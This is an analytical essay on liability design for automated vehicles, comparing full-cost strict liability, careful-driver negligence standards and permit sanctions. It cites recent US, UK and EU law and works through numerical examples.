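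This version would also help with enforcement. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that if damages go to the state, victims have no reason to sue. Shavell acknowledges that the two sides could also avoid the entire payment by hiding the crash. He would require reports from the vehicles' electronic systems, and he expects people to insure themselves against their own losses. A passenger who could collect $25,000 would be a useful check on those reports.

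Large fleets raise a different problem. Shavell's model leaves out rented vehicles and assumes that the people in a crash are strangers who choose their cars separately. He notes that if they decided together, charging each of them the full loss would make them spend too much on safety and travel too little. A robotaxi company makes the decisions for both cars when two of its own collide. Ordinary strict liability already makes it pay both passengers, $50,000 in all, so charging it that amount for each car would double the bill. The state would have to charge the company only once for the total loss in such a collision.

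Special rules are less necessary when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, because the victim suffers almost all of the harm and the developer receives no payment that would cancel out the damages it pays. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's carelessness, may work tolerably well in such cases.

### Multiplying the charge for harms that go undetected

All of these rules fail if nobody traces the harm to the car. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed how the size of a fine can make up for a low chance of conviction, and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell later applied the same reasoning to punitive damages. If a claim for outcome *i* succeeds with probability *qᵢ*, the charge in each successful claim should be

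$$d_i=\frac{h_i}{q_i},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ell_i=q_i\,d_i=h_i.$$

In the hard-braking example, drivers traced the $20,000 collision to the car only one time in ten. With a multiplier of ten, the developer pays $200,000 whenever they do. Its expected charge for the collision rises from $2,000 to the full cost of $20,000, so the $5,000 scrape becomes the cheaper option.

The multiplier has to differ between outcomes, because a uniform one would leave the order of their expected charges unchanged. Someone must estimate how often each kind of harm goes undetected, which is hard because undetected cases are missing from the records. A rough estimate can still be enough. If the court in this example believed that drivers traced one collision in five, it would charge $100,000, and the expected charge of $10,000 would still exceed the $5,000 for the scrape.

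A large multiplier also makes concealment more profitable. If the developer could halve the chance of detection by storing less video, it would save an average of $1,000 per collision without the multiplier and $10,000 with it. The formula works only if the developer cannot control *qᵢ*, so it requires mandatory crash reports or another independent source of evidence. When *qᵢ* is practically zero, as it is for a cyclist who gives up cycling after a frightening pass, no finite charge is large enough.

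American courts have limited room to multiply damages this way. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. The hard-braking case just fits, with $180,000 in punitive damages on top of $20,000 in compensatory damages. A harm that people trace to the developer only one time in fifty would need a ratio of 49 to 1. A statutory fine would suit such a harm better.

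### Careless drivers and pedestrians

Full compensation can make potential victims less careful. A driver who knows that the developer of an automated vehicle will pay for any collision has less to lose by following that vehicle too closely. Economists call this moral hazard. People could also become less careful around automated vehicles under other liability rules if they expect the vehicles to avoid every crash.

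Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a three-level game. At the lowest level, human drivers choose how carefully to drive, given how careful everyone else is. Above them, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors will be, anticipating how drivers will respond. At the top, a lawmaker sets the rule for dividing losses, anticipating how the manufacturer and drivers will respond. In simulations, human drivers could become less careful as they came to see the road as safer, and the choice of liability rule greatly affected overall welfare. The simulations show that drivers could respond this way under plausible assumptions, but they do not measure how often real drivers do.

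In the model, traffic would still be far from Shavell's all-automated road if a fifth of vehicles were automated. If a fraction *s* of vehicles are automated and they mix evenly with the rest, both vehicles are automated in *s*² of encounters and only one is in 2*s*(1 − *s*). At one fifth, 4% of encounters would be between two automated vehicles, 32% would be mixed and 64% would be between two human drivers. Shavell thinks his rule could also cover human drivers, since a driver who had to pay the state for the other side's loss would have every reason to take care.

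Guerra and colleagues propose manufacturer residual liability, which keeps payments between private parties. It applies to robots with a human operator, such as surgical robots. If only the operator or only the victim was negligent, that person bears the loss. If both were negligent, an ordinary negligence rule applies between them. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if its product had no defect.

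Operators and victims take care to escape liability, so the manufacturer ends up paying for the accidents that remain. Let *r* be its spending on research and let *K*/*r* be the expected accident loss when everyone is careful, so that more research means less harm. The manufacturer minimises

$$r+\frac{K}{r},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\sqrt{K}.$$

With an invented *K* of 100, a manufacturer that pays for all accident losses spends 10 on research and accidents cost another 10, for a total of 20. If it had to pay only a quarter of the losses, it would spend 5 on research and accidents would cost 20, raising the total to 25. Guerra and colleagues add that manufacturers will pass their liability on in their prices, which makes unsafe robots more expensive and drives them out of the market.

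The model explicitly excludes fully autonomous robots because they have no operator to motivate. Without an operator, the rule would reduce to strict liability with a defence for the victim's negligence. Developers would again have no financial reason to make the software spare Casey's careless teenagers. This hardly matters in the model, where everybody ends up being careful, but real teenagers are sometimes careless, as when they run after a ball.

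A state could avoid the dilemma by separating what the developer pays from what the victim receives. The developer would pay for the full harm in every case, a careless victim would receive a reduced award, and the state would keep the difference. Shavell developed this idea for a different problem, but this looks like its most useful application to automated vehicles.

### What a life and an injury should cost

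Making a developer pay the full cost of a death requires putting a dollar value on it. American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people will give up to reduce small risks of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2023. The department values injuries as fractions of that amount, including 59.3% for a critical injury, 26.6% for a severe one and 10.5% for a serious one. The invented harms of 10 and 6 in the pedestrian example have nearly the same ratio as the department's values for a death and a critical injury.

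Wrongful-death awards can fall far below this figure, as in the case of the retired man without dependents. If developers paid the official value for every death, with the state collecting whatever the relatives could not claim, a death would always cost them more than an injury. The incentive to drive less carefully in poor districts would also disappear, because the official value does not vary with the victim's income.

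Developers can rank harms correctly only if every kind of harm is measured on the same scale. The official value is uncertain, and if it is too low while repair bills are exact, the developer has a reason to prevent vehicle damage at some risk to people.

Caps on damages stop a developer's charges from rising with the harm once the harm exceeds the cap. Maryland, for example, limits what a victim can recover for pain and suffering. In an invented example, a state sets the limit at $1 million, and a car must choose between a 40% chance of causing $3 million of suffering and a 60% chance of causing $1 million. The expected harm is $1.2 million for the first option and $600,000 for the second, but the expected charges are $400,000 and $600,000, so the cap makes the first option cheaper for the developer even though its expected harm is twice as large.

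A company's assets act as a cap on what it pays, because a firm that has only $10 million loses no more from a $50 million crash than from a $10 million one. Alphabet could pay for almost any single crash, but a start-up might not. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer monitors the risk and adjusts its premiums. California requires a developer to show that it can pay $5 million before testing on public roads, which is less than half the value the federal government assigns to one life. Multiplying charges to make up for undetected harms would exhaust a small firm's assets even sooner.

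### Charging the safer car too much

Developers worry more about paying too much. Marchant (2012) warned that liability could hold manufacturers back even if automated vehicles made crashes rarer or milder. For example, suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, and manufacturers pay for five of them while drivers and their insurers pay for the rest. If automated vehicles cut the total to 50 but manufacturers pay for all of them, manufacturers end up paying for ten times as many crashes as before.

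This is a flaw in full-cost liability only if human drivers don't pay in full too. If they do, the manufacturer can add the cost of 50 crashes to its price, and customers will still save money because they no longer need to insure against 100. But human drivers often pay much less than the cost of the harm they do. California lets a private driver carry as little as $30,000 of cover for injuries to one person, and many drivers have few assets beyond their insurance. If developers pay for everything and drivers do not, a safer automated vehicle can cost more to use than a dangerous human-driven one, and people will keep driving themselves. Applying full-cost liability only to automated vehicles may therefore lead to more crashes than treating both kinds of vehicle equally.

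Courts might also make developers pay for more than the harm their automated vehicles cause. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) examined earlier product cases and how juries are likely to react, and concluded that manufacturers are right to worry. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) gave 967 trial judges, most of them American, a short description of a crash in which a taxi hit a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had confused either a human driver or an automated vehicle's sensors. The judges also read that human-driven and automated cars had similar accident rates.

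In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the blame between the taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the blame when it was automated and 43% when a human drove it. The states involved give nothing to a victim who bears more than half the blame, so the pedestrian would have recovered something under 67% of the judges' decisions in the automated case and 51% in the human one. The driver's name may also have mattered. Judges in two of the states assigned 39% of the blame to a driver named "Brad" and 47% to one named "Bonnie", and Bonnie's share did not differ significantly from the automated taxi's.

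The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability, though 97 of them gave no figure. The average award was $330,000 against the automated taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. Both medians were $100,000, so the difference in averages came from the extremes. In the automated case, 6% of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% in the human case. Awards of $1 million or more came from 13% of judges in the automated case and 9% in the human case. That gap was not statistically significant, but an analysis of all the awards together found a significant difference.

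The damages result is better evidence of bias than the blame result, because the injuries were identical and fault was no longer in dispute. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have imagined that the automated vehicle hit at a higher speed, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or may have wanted to punish the company. The blame result has a more reasonable explanation, which is that judges expect more of a machine. Both experiments used brief written summaries, whereas a developer at a real trial would present its safety record.

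Charging 29% more for every injury would not make a car choose the worse manoeuvre, though it would make automated driving more expensive. The extra blame could even improve the car's choices, because the developer has more reason to avoid hitting careless pedestrians if judges let more of them recover damages.

In a post on Robohub, Brad Templeton suggested a temporary rule under which a developer whose system is at fault pays double what a human driver would. He put the average cost of human crashes at about 6 cents a mile in insurance premiums. A system as safe as a human driver would then cost 12 cents a mile, so developers would have to halve the crash rate to match the human figure. By the same arithmetic, a system that prevented 40% of crashes would cost 7.2 cents a mile, still more than a human driver. Doubling would also leave every penalty asymmetry in place, and if two automated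 cars were both liable, the doubled payments would cancel out just as single payments would. Doubling would charge developers exactly the full cost of their harms only if victims traced half of all harms of every kind.

### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union has moved closer to full-cost liability with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

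The revised directive explicitly treats software, including artificial intelligence, as a product. While the software remains under its control, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This matters for automated vehicles because an update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight. The directive also abolishes the €500 threshold for property claims. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, which they could previously do at €70 million or more.

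Other changes make harms easier to trace. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules raise *qᵢ* in the formula for expected charges, probably most for harms whose proof depends on the developer's own data.

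The claimant must still establish a defect, though a presumption may help, so a developer whose car was as safe as people are entitled to expect pays nothing under the directive for the harm the car causes. National law still sets the compensation for a death or an injury, and courts may reduce an award for the victim's own fault. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a car has to hit either a family's car or a builder's van, a developer that considered only this directive would have a reason to choose the van, although the builder may be able to sue under other national rules.

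## The case for judging the vehicle's conduct against a careful driver

Full-cost liability works only if someone sets the right damages for every harm. A court that judges conduct does not need damages to be that accurate. It decides whether the vehicle drove as a careful driver would have, and the developer pays only if it did not. Choosing whom to hit by the size of the payout is careless, so a developer whose vehicle does this to save money is liable.

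In the pedestrian example, manoeuvre B was far more likely to kill the man than A, yet it cost the developer 2.5 against 3.7. Those sums assumed that the developer pays whichever manoeuvre the car picks. Suppose instead that the developer was not at fault for the emergency, and so is liable only if the car chooses carelessly between the two. A careful driver picks A, so A costs nothing and B costs up to 2.5. Even if the court reasoned that the man would have been injured anyway, and awarded damages only if he died, B's 50% chance of a death charged at 1 would still cost 0.5. A remains cheaper even if the awards are badly wrong and most victims fail to prove their case, because the charges only have to be above zero, rather than proportional to the harm as under strict liability.

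This no longer works if the developer was already at fault. If the car got into the emergency by speeding, the developer pays for either outcome, so the sums return to 3.7 and 2.5 and B is again the cheaper manoeuvre.

### The Hand test at a crosswalk

Learned Hand's test requires a precaution when its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the resulting loss. For a single precaution, *P* is best read as the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability.

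In the earlier crosswalk example, slowing down cost one cent in lost time and lowered the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 100 million. If a court values a life at the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million, then

$$P\times L=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}\times \$13{,}200{,}000=13.2\text{ cents}.$$

The burden is one cent, so a car that doesn't slow down is driving negligently. The calculation doesn't depend on the pedestrian's income, and the careful driver slows down in rich and poor districts alike.

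The developer may still prefer to be negligent, because the court uses the real loss to decide whether the car was careless, but wrongful-death law sets the award. Where the average award is $500,000, the developer saves half a cent by not slowing. A conduct standard therefore works best when the manoeuvres being compared cost the same. When care costs extra, the award has to be large enough to remove the saving from negligence. Here, any award above $1 million would do that, which is far less than the $13.2 million that full-cost liability would require.

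### Judging the driving or the design

When both parties to an accident are human, negligence rules can in theory make both careful. Drivers take due care to escape liability, and pedestrians take care because they bear the loss if the driver was careful. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) asked whether negligence rules still work this way when software drives the car.

In his model, an encounter between a car and a pedestrian can go wrong in many ways, and the developer pays in advance for software that can handle some share of them. The software always avoids the crash in those cases, at no further cost, but is useless in the rest, where only the pedestrian's care helps. With no liability, the developer spends nothing on widening the software's range. Under strict liability with no defence, pedestrians have no reason to take care, and the developer overspends to make up for it.

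Several rules from the negligence family avoid both problems. The court can ask whether the developer designed software that handles a wide enough range of situations, or it can impose strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness. Comparative versions of these rules also work. But ordinary damages may be too low to deter carelessness under these rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's basic software meets 100 encounters a year that it cannot handle, and a better version meets 10. In each encounter, a careful pedestrian spends $40 worth of effort staying out of the way and still faces $60 of expected injury. The better version therefore saves 90 × $100 = $9,000. If it costs $7,000 more, a careful developer chooses it. A careless developer pays only for the injuries, 100 × $60 = $6,000, and so saves $1,000. Talley's remedy is to add the value of the pedestrian's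 effort to the damages, which raises the careless developer's bill to $10,000.

Talley's basic model assumes that pedestrians can see that a car is automated, how good its software is, and whether it can handle the situation they are both in. He shows that the results hold if pedestrians can only guess the quality of the software, but the analysis gets more complicated if they cannot tell whether the car can cope. Almost nobody who steps off a kerb in front of a robotaxi can tell. That matters because Talley also finds that pedestrians should often be more careful around automated vehicles than around human drivers, and people can hardly meet a higher standard that applies only in situations they can't recognise.

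Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want courts to ask whether the software took due care while driving. Talley thinks this question makes no sense in the model, where the software either prevents the crash completely or cannot help. Widen and Koopman propose that legislatures create a legal category, the "computer driver", so that a victim can sue the manufacturer for negligent driving much as he would sue a human driver. The model statute in Widen and Koopman (2024), *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, makes a computer driver negligent if it takes less care than one would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, says the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. Product liability would keep its more usual role, but everyday crashes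 would no longer depend on it.

This would make ordinary cases much simpler. The cyclist with the broken leg could show the court a recording of the turn, and would not need an expert to find the flaw in the planner or describe a better planner. The proposal also keeps the existing division of labour in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers.

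Widen and Koopman's argument is more convincing than Talley's because real software is neither perfect inside its range nor useless outside it, and Talley's objection depends on assuming that it is both. The Waymo at the flooded road, for example, slowed for the water but drove on. A jury can decide whether a careful driver would have stopped, and a developer that loses such cases has a reason to look for a design that avoids them. English courts hold even learners to the standard of a competent driver. By the same logic, a developer could not defend itself by saying that its training data contained no floods.

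A different weakness of the careful-driver standard is that it may be too lenient for a vehicle that can sense more than a human. An automated vehicle's sensors may detect a man in dark clothes on an unlit road long before any human would see him. If the vehicle hits him, it may still have driven as well as a careful human would have, and the developer would then owe nothing under this standard for failing to use the sensor data. Courts could raise the standard as the technology improves, or the victim could bring a product liability claim instead.

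Cars that hand control back to a human need further rules, because otherwise a developer could escape blame by handing over at the last second. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman set out four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and say who is primarily responsible in each. Under their model statute, a court also could not find the human at fault during part of the handover.

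Law professor Richard Epstein argues in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the rules of the road should change with technology but the rules of liability should not. Liability rules changed little as stagecoaches gave way to railways and then to cars, and he thinks this stability spared each new industry the losses that come with legal uncertainty. For accidents between strangers on a highway, however, he wants to keep strict liability rather than negligence. A court would ask whether a party complied with the rules of the road and whether it caused the harm, and would ignore how much care it took. Every automated vehicle would carry an identifier naming one solvent company that is liable to the victim and then recovers what it can from its suppliers.

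Epstein's approach spares courts the Hand calculation and makes verdicts easier for developers to predict. But a yes-or-no test of compliance can't rank two lawful manoeuvres. If a car chooses the less careful one, a court can fault it only by applying a standard of care.

### Careful in this crash or safer on average

By March 2026 no American legislature had adopted a standard for a "reasonable computer driver", according to the National Law Review advisory. In April a Missouri Senate committee was considering two bills that would have assigned liability for negligent operation of automated vehicles as well as for product defects. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposed them, arguing that nobody had yet shown existing law to be inadequate and that courts could adapt it case by case.

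The Utah Legislature's bill *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), effective 6 May 2026, instead rules out negligence claims against the makers of Level 4 and Level 5 systems. A victim can claim from the vehicle's owner or dispatcher without proving fault, but can recover at most $100,000, including costs and fees, and less if the victim was also careless. To win a product claim instead, the victim must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the system causes more injuries than humans would, "at scale and in the aggregate". The maker has a complete defence if its system reduces injuries overall. Punitive damages are not available for these vehicles, and the special rules expire in July 2030.

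*Utah lawmakers approve legal framework for driverless cars, hoping to attract companies* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, said companies cannot gauge their risks with an untested technology and that some certainty would make Utah more attractive to them. A spokesman for a lawyers' association replied that there was too little safety data to know whether the bill struck the right balance.

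For a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall, the Utah rules remove almost all the pressure that a conduct standard would apply. How the car drove in any one crash no longer matters, and a serious injury and a death can each cost the developer $100,000. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, cited by the Reason Foundation, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than with human drivers. Such figures would do much to establish the defence in Utah, though they don't show whether a particular car should have slowed down for a particular child.

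Koopman and Widen therefore treat lower average risk as only one of several criteria for acceptable safety. They also require that automated vehicles not shift risk onto vulnerable people and not drive negligently. A low average can hide either failure. For example, a company could save many passengers and still endanger more pedestrians than before.

Even an attentive-driver benchmark can be too narrow. Waymo compares its system with an imaginary human who is never impaired and always watches the road. After a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica, Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasted this benchmark with Koopman's test. A comparison of reaction times begins when the hazard appears, but Koopman would ask whether the car should have been driving so fast on a crowded street outside a school.

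### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has written a careful-driver standard into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, ministers will use the Statement when they authorise a vehicle and in their annual assessment of the fleet's performance.

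The careful-driver standard determines whether a vehicle may be on the road, not who compensates a victim. Under a separate act of 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if it was driving carefully. The insurer pays less if the victim was careless.

The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026, of which the sixth is the most relevant. Under that principle, as summarised in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), vehicles should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and everyone else, avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and try to minimise the potential for harm once a risk has arisen. A fleet that drove less carefully in poor districts would breach this principle even if doing so did not increase the damages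 it paid and its overall record were excellent.

In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, consider the wording too weak. They want vehicles to take active steps to reduce risk, not just "seek" to reduce it, as in the draft. They also object that the seventh principle's phrase "considerate around" cyclists, children and disabled people sounds like a lower standard than careful and competent driving. They report that officials think the standard could later be used to judge collisions and decide on sanctions, which would bring it closer to a test of fault.

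The consultation closed on 9 September. In October, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, reported that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the Statement before it takes effect. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the government to lay the Statement before Parliament in 2027. At the end of 2026, the careful and competent driver standard is in the Act, but the principles that would help define it are still in draft. techUK supports the standard and approves of building it from behaviours instead of numerical targets, but asks for more guidance on what the principles mean in practice.

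### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An engineer can't program a car to be "careful and competent" without turning the phrase into numbers. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed a way to do this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules of driving into formulas. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where it cannot see, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. A car that always obeys the formulas should never be to blame for a crash, and if every road user obeyed them there would be no crashes.

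The simplest formula gives the safe distance behind another car:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v<sub>r</sub>* is the speed of the rear car and *v<sub>f</sub>* that of the front car. The formula covers the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may be accelerating at *a* all that time, and then it brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder.

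Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s² (all illustrative values). Then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40.4\text{ metres},$$

which is a gap of about two seconds, much as driving instructors recommend.

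The model gives a precise safe distance, but that distance depends on the numbers people put into it. If a developer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 32 metres. A car that follows at 32 metres will hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s², even though it did everything the model required. On the developer's assumptions, the driver who braked too hard is to blame. Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore decides who pays, and developers would like to choose them.

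RSS has influenced engineering more than law. Mobileye builds it into its own systems, and the engineering body IEEE drew on it for IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard published in 2022. That standard lists the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users but does not set their values. Neither the Utah bill nor Britain's draft principles contain a formula like the one in RSS. A regulator could still use RSS as evidence, since a car that followed at 15 metres in the example above would be hard to describe as careful under any plausible assumptions.

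### Careless pedestrians

A developer that is liable only when it is at fault gains nothing by preventing a crash for which no court would blame it. Suppose a pedestrian starts to cross against the signal some way ahead of an automated vehicle that has a green light. The vehicle could slow down now, or keep its speed and rely on her to notice it and stop. If the law allows the second choice, the developer's vehicles save a little time in each such encounter, but some pedestrians will not notice them and may be hit.

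The usual reply is comparative negligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easing off costs 2 cents and prevents 20 cents of expected harm, and that a court would put 60% of the blame on the pedestrian. The developer would then expect to pay 8 cents if its car kept going, so the car would ease off. If the court put 95% of the blame on the pedestrian, the expected payment would be 1 cent and the car would keep going. It would also keep going at 60% in states that bar recovery once the victim bears half the blame.

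But a court divides the blame only after finding the car careless. The better reply is that careful drivers do brake for people who break the rules. Hand's *P* is the chance of an accident given how people actually behave, and a company whose cars pass thousands of crosswalks a day knows how often somebody steps out against the lights. The fifth RSS rule and the sixth British principle also support this reading. On this reading, the standard includes a duty to avoid harm when possible, and a car that could brake for a pedestrian but doesn't because it has a green light fails to meet it. The developer still pays less for hitting careless people than careful ones, because damages are reduced by the victim's share of the blame.

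Some of that discount may be fair. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen argues that when somebody has to bear a risk, it should be whoever is responsible for creating it. In his first case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can only hit the three or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer at the man. The students do not deserve to die, but they could easily have known the danger and avoided it, and the man should not be harmed for the sake of their fun.

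In his second case, the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs over a barrier onto an open road. They had every reason to think the route was closed to traffic. They caused the danger just as much as the students did, but they aren't morally responsible for it, so the driver should steer towards the one man to save the three.

If Kauppinen is right, a rule that favours the passenger over Casey's five careless teenagers is less perverse than Casey suggests, though the teenagers' age would reduce their responsibility. But Kauppinen's argument does not generally favour passengers. Anyone who chooses to travel by car knowingly creates some risk, however careful they are, while someone sunbathing in a park does not. If the car must endanger one of the two, he would by default have it endanger the passenger. But because the passenger's responsibility is slight, he suggests that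 the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4 in 5 chance of endangering the passenger. He assumes that the programmer has no special duty to either person. This assumption is doubtful for a robotaxi company, which has sold the passenger a ride and may owe its passengers the utmost care under Californian law.

A developer whose car could have stopped cannot rely on Kauppinen's principle, because the principle applies only when somebody must bear the risk. In most encounters with a careless pedestrian, the car can brake at little risk to anyone.

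He also doubts that software can apply the principle. To distinguish the reckless students from the lost marathon runners, a car would have to determine within a second what each group knew and what else they could have done. He does not expect current or near-future vehicles to manage this, and suggests that human drivers might take over where such judgments matter, even if this led to more accidents overall. That is not possible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. A simpler test, such as whether someone is on a marked crosswalk, would treat both groups alike.

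A court can determine after a crash whether someone misread a sign or ignored it. This is a reason for the car to protect everyone equally and for fault to affect only how the losses are divided. Negligence law does not separate protection from compensation, because reducing a careless victim's award also reduces what the developer pays, and with it the developer's incentive to protect careless people.

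## The case for permits and prohibitions instead of prices

Strict liability and negligence both rely on making a developer pay damages. If the damages are too low, or a court reduces them because the victim was careless, the developer may find it cheaper to pay than to drive safely. The third view is that some conduct should be prohibited even if the developer is willing to pay for any harm that results. A robotaxi company should not be allowed to drive through a fire scene or past a school bus that is letting children off. If its cars keep doing so, it should lose permission to operate them.

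This view is most persuasive where other people have to rely on what the vehicle does. A fire crew needs the street to be clear, and a payment to the city next year does not restore the time the crew lost. Damages are also a poor measure of such conduct, because most cars that stray into a fire scene hurt nobody, and when someone dies after a delay, the family will struggle to prove that the delay caused the death. A permit authority can act without waiting for an injury. For example, it can act against a close pass that frightened a cyclist into giving up cycling, because California forbids drivers to pass a bicycle too closely even if they do not touch it.

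### Prices and sanctions

The legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is money that someone must pay to do what the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids. A parking meter charges a price and a parking ticket is a sanction, even if both cost $30. The authority is content for drivers to park at a meter if they pay, but it uses tickets to keep them out of spaces where parking is forbidden.

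Cooter focused mainly on what the authority needs to know in each case. Suppose a car can pass a school at one of four speeds. The invented numbers below give the cost of one trip in cents.

| Speed | Lost time | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost if it pays half the harm | Developer's cost if it pays double the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 8.0 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 | **9.6** |
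| 20 mph | 6.0 | 2.0 | **8.0** | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 25 mph | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.8 | **6.8** | 12.8 |
| 30 mph | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

The best speed is 20 mph, and a developer that pays for exactly the harm it causes will choose it. If the price is set at half the harm, the developer will choose 25 mph, and if it is set at double the harm, the developer will choose 15 mph.

Now suppose the law forbids driving faster than 20 mph. Breaking the rule saves the developer at most 2 cents a trip, so any expected sanction above 2 cents keeps the car at 20, whether it is 3 cents or $3. The authority can therefore be badly wrong about the size of the sanction without changing how the car drives. But it must choose the right speed, because if it enforces a limit of 15 mph, the car drives at 15 and every trip costs society 0.8 cents more than it should.

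Cooter concluded that officials should use prices when they know the harm better than the right conduct, and sanctions when the reverse is true. Sanctions therefore suit emergency scenes, where officials know that the car should stay out but can't say how much harm its presence does. The choice of sensors is better suited to prices, because no regulator knows how much a developer should spend on them.

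Negligence law also makes costs jump when driving goes from careful to careless, but only by the amount of the damages. That is why a $500,000 award was too small to make the car slow down at the crosswalk in the earlier example. The threat of losing a permit makes the jump much larger.

### California's notices and permits

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, updated in April 2026, contains the state's rules for commercial fleets. Since 1 July, a developer has had 72 hours to forward each notice of noncompliance from the police to the DMV. If the driving looked dangerous, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

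Emergency officials can also send a developer a message marking out an area to avoid. The developer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out of it. The deadline applies to the instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave, though some press accounts describe a duty to clear the area within two minutes. If cars break the restriction, the developer's permit can be restricted or suspended, depending on the circumstances, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

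Until April the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce the number of cars, exclude certain roads, areas or weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a human in the vehicle. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately if the fleet poses an imminent hazard or if the developer has misrepresented safety information. The developer can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the immediate order stays in force in the meantime.

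The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the developer has fixed the problem. A restriction therefore costs the developer more the longer the repair takes, which gives the developer a strong reason to hurry.

The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that a notice has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine, and loses their licence after enough tickets. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, quotes the department as saying it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit "if the manufacturer is unable to remediate the issue". Under that policy, a developer that repairs each fault after the first notice may never face a penalty. This is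 reasonable for a fault that nobody foresaw, but too lenient for one that the developer knew about and did not repair until an officer noticed it.

### The fine for blocking first responders

On 30 September 2026 California's governor approved Senate Bill 1246, which adds fines. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), allows 30 minutes from when an emergency official asks the company to send a technician, so a car that has blocked a fire engine for 20 minutes before the request gets another 30. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) described the law more broadly, as fining operators up to $10,000 if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

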